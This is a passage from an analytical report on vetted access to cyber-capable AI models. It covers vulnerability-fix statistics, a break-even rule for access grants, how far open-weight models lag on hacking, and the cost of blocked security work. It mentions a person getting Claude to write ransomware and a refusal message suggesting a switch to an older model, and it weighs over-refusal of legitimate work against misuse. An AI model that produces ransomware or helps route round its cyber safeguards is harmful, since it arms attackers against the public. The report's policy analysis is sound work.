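|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The 217 fixes and the 10,000 serious flaws are mostly in different software, so dividing one by the other does not show that Glasswing fixed about 2% of what it found. The ledger covers Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

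VulnCheck instead compares the fixes with all 37,966 findings from the open-source scans, which gives about 0.6%. This is too harsh, because most of those findings are candidates that nobody outside Anthropic has checked. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) also counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report, which is about 12% of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic has reported. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen notes, and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is neutral.

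Even 12% is low after seven months, mainly because there are too few people. Many maintainers are volunteers. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic has outside security firms check some findings first, but it sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had reviewed 34 and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Anthropic's much better figure, that 94.2% of reviewed findings are valid, comes from the outside firms. It includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

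### From flaws fixed to harm prevented

A fix prevents harm only if it reaches a vulnerable computer before an attacker who would have used the flaw. The public counts track a fix only until the maintainer releases a patch. Anthropic says that patches are a better measure of impact than confirmed flaws, but warns that users may not have installed them widely.

VulnCheck has linked 442 entries in the CVE catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but attackers would also exploit few of the flaws if the programme were working well, since they can't do much with a flaw that everyone has already patched.

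The duplicates are ambiguous too. If somebody else had already reported a flaw, Anthropic's report probably added little. But if two people can find the same flaw independently, so can a criminal, which makes it more urgent to fix.

As a very rough estimate, the patches prevented the exploitation of about three flaws, assuming attackers would have exploited the 629 patched flaws at the same rate as the 442, or about 0.45%. The harm this prevented depends on how widely the affected software is used, since three flaws in popular web server software could let attackers into thousands of companies. The estimate also leaves out everything the partners fixed privately, so it can't show whether Glasswing was worth it.

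The evidence about who should get access is better. Claude Security is an Anthropic product that searches a company's code for flaws and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic says this is because the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer. The flaws may have been easier or less serious, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models, but it suggests that an issuer should ask applicants who will fix the flaws they find.

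Cornelißen's own, much smaller service checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them.

### A break-even rule

The earlier rule for approving applicants weighed the benefit of a grant against the harm that a malicious holder would do. It helps to split that harm into two parts, so that a grant is worthwhile if

B > p × a × H,

where B is still the benefit, p is the probability of misuse, a is the added capability and H is now the harm of a successful attack. Added capability here means how much the grant raises a malicious holder's chance of causing that harm, compared with the tools they could get anyway.

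Suppose Alder Security's test is worth $50,000 to Northmere, a successful attack would do $100 million of harm, and the grant would raise an attacker's chance of success by 20 percentage points. Misuse would then cost $20 million on average. The grant's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm only if the chance of misuse is below $50,000 ÷ $20,000,000, which is 0.25%, or 1 in 400.

These inputs are illustrative, and the answer is very sensitive to them.

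| Benefit | Added capability | Harm | Misuse must be rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 20% | $100 million | 1 in 400 |
| $5,000 | 20% | $100 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| $50,000 | 2% | $100 million | 1 in 40 |
| $50,000 | 20% | $10 billion | 1 in 40,000 |

The hypothetical check described earlier left a risk of about 1 in 19,000 among the applicants it approved. That risk is low enough for the first three rows but about twice the acceptable level for the last.

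None of the inputs is easy to measure. The benefit should include only what Alder couldn't have done with a public model, and it falls to almost nothing if Northmere never fixes the gateway. The probability of misuse is hard to estimate because no approved user is known to have attacked anyone. Added capability changes whenever a new model comes out.

Harm is the hardest quantity to estimate. Suppose 99% of successful attacks would cost $1 million each and the other 1% would cost $10 billion each. The average is about $101 million, nearly all of it from the rare, larger attacks. An issuer that looked only at typical attacks would put the harm at $1 million and might accept a 25% chance of misuse when the average harm justifies only about 0.25%.

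The rule also treats a dollar of harm to a stranger as equal to a dollar of benefit to Northmere. That is reasonable for society as a whole. But the utility gets the benefit and the vendor gets the fee, while most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

### Open-weight models

One objection is that restricting access is pointless if a criminal can download a similar model for free. According to TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in its test.

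How much open-weight models help depends on how far they lag behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

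The newest estimate seems to be in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It covers the later GLM-5.3 and puts the lag at six to seven months. Epoch and the institute used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

A model that is a few months behind can still be much less capable. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi never wrote an exploit that let the attacker run any code they liked. The strongest closed models, tested without their usual safeguards, did so for an average of 20 flaws. But Kimi completed the simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can already break into a small, poorly defended company if someone gives it a way in.

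Closed models have since improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the two Astra models, again with their safeguards off, succeeded in every run they completed.

The best reply to the objection is that restricted access only has to delay attackers. If open-weight models are six months behind, defenders have about six months to fix what the restricted model can find. Anthropic said in May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so six months is long enough to fix any one flaw. But maintainers could not clear the queue of nearly 5,000 reports in that time, because it is growing much faster than they can work through it.

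Mythos Preview came out in April, so if the lag holds, open-weight models should be reaching its level about now. They may take longer. The institute warned that it couldn't predict from its measurements whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that month.

Some supporters of open models are having second thoughts. After "Black October", a month when a wave of critical flaws was disclosed, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise.

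A better open-weight model reduces the capability that a grant adds. If that added capability falls from 20% to 2%, the issuer can accept ten times the risk of misuse under the break-even rule. An issuer should therefore review its tiers whenever a strong open-weight model appears, since a restriction that is never lifted would eventually inconvenience only honest people. The objection is right about old capabilities but much weaker for new ones.

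### Who gets the head start

Restricted access also tends to favour organisations that are large, American or well connected. Glasswing began in April with partners such as Apple and Microsoft. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA, the US government's cyberdefence agency, got full access to the model only in about the second week of June. If CISA had to wait two months, a smaller organisation such as a county hospital had little chance of getting access.

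Early access is also worth money. A security company with a restricted model can find flaws that its competitors miss and tell customers it passed the vetting. RUSI similarly argues that early government access and trusted-partner status could become a commercial advantage for AI developers. While the criteria for trusted partners stay unpublished, a company left out may suspect that it lacked the right contacts. RUSI also argues that governments can pressure developers more easily when each one negotiates alone, and that a shared standard would help developers resist.

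Foreign users have had an extra reason to look for alternatives since the June shutdown. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

AI developers can fairly reply that they have to start somewhere, and that giving access to the biggest software makers protects the most people. When the Linux Foundation's developers fix a flaw, the county hospital gets the fix without applying for access. This is a good reason to choose makers of widely used software, but their access does less to address the hospital's own mistakes, such as a badly configured login page, and doesn't help a small testing firm that is losing clients to a rival with better access.

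Money would help, and in August Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security (TNW, 2026). The grants will pay for patching, automating scans and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. But the credits presumably pay for use of Anthropic's models, and maintainers' scarcest resource is their own time. Issuers could also reserve places for firms that serve small utilities and hospitals, and accept a client's reference from them in place of the accreditation a large firm would show.

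### The cost of blocked work

In April, Helton, the security professional who later got Claude to write ransomware, asked Claude Code to find interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks. Git hooks are small programs that run automatically when a programmer does something like saving a change to the code. The service blocked the request as a violation of its cyber rules and pointed Helton to the application form. The error message also suggested switching to an older model if the refusals continued. Approval took a few days.

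Delaying one question by a few days is a small loss, but such losses add up. In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 applicants are malicious. With the figures from the break-even example, catching 95% of them prevents 9.5 × $20 million, or $190 million, of expected harm. Wrongly refusing about 500 honest people loses 500 × $50,000, or $25 million. The check is clearly worth having, even though the average applicant's risk, 1 in 1,000, was already under the 1 in 400 limit.

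Suppose each day of waiting costs an approved applicant $1,000. About 9,490 approved applicants are honest, so each extra day of review costs them about $9.5 million in total.

| Length of review | Cost of waiting | Cost of wrong refusals | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | $19 million | $25 million | $190 million | $146 million |
| 14 days | $133 million | $25 million | $190 million | $32 million |
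| 21 days | $199 million | $25 million | $190 million | −$34 million |

With these numbers, any review longer than about 17 days does more harm than good, mostly because honest people have to wait. Anthropic's Red Team reviews, which already take more than two weeks, may be close to that limit. The calculation understates the benefit of slow reviews, because more criminals would apply if there were no check. It still suggests that an issuer with money to spend should hire more reviewers before adding requirements.

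The largest known loss of this kind came from the June export order, not from vetting.

### Alternatives to a grant

Developers can avoid much of this paperwork by releasing a model to everyone with strong safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies did so in 2025, after their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a Mythos-class model. Less than three weeks later, it released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered strong enough.

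General release gives organizations such as county hospitals access on the first day. But the safeguards must prevent misuse by anyone in the world, on models that can now break into a well-secured network without human help. Safeguards strict enough to do this will also block a lot of legitimate security work, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI offer vetted access as well.

Permanent refusal is simpler and needs no vetting. It is the right choice when the potential harm is so large that no realistic check could reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level, as with a full method for making a pandemic pathogen. It also suits tasks that almost no defender needs, such as writing ready-to-use ransomware. Permanently refusing to write exploits, however, would create the overhang that differential access is meant to prevent, perhaps within six or seven months.

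The most promising alternative is a finished defensive tool that gives customers the results of a powerful model without letting them give the model other tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes one. The customer picks some code and starts a scan. Claude traces how data moves through the program, lists each suspected flaw with its severity, a confidence level and steps to reproduce it, and writes instructions for a patch. A scan with the more powerful Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced in August, gives the customer no other access to that model, and a person has to approve every patch.

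Such a tool suits the many organisations that only want their own code fixed. It also avoids most questions about the user's intent, since a request to scan and patch a program is much narrower than a request for an exploit.

But scan results could also help criminals. A criminal could copy an open-source program, scan it as if it were their own and get a list of flaws with instructions for reproducing them. They would still have to write the exploit, though an open-weight model might soon help with that. The scanning service could recognise well-known open-source code and send serious findings to its maintainers first, although that would add to their backlog of reports.

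A developer can also sell security testing itself. Its staff would use the restricted model to attack a client's network and then report the results, so no customer would have access to the model. The developer would still have to confirm that the client owned the network, and it would compete with any of its customers that sell the same service.

| Option | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
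| General release with safeguards | Everyday coding and defence | Safeguards block some honest work, and attackers keep looking for ways round them |
| Permanent refusal | Catastrophic capabilities, and acts that defenders rarely need | Defenders fall behind once attackers get the capability elsewhere |
| Finished defensive tool | Owners who want to fix their own code | Can't test a live network, and its findings may help attackers |
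| Testing by the developer's own staff | A few critical systems | Expensive, slow to expand and bad for independent testers |
| Grant | Skilled testers with an unusual job | Vetting takes time and can fail |

Northmere could get quite far without a grant. A public model could help its staff read their logs, and a scanning tool could check the code of its customer website. Neither would reveal that the staff gateway leads to a supplier's server, because that flaw is in how the machines are connected, not in any one program. To find it, the testers have to attack the live system, and they need a model that will help them do so.
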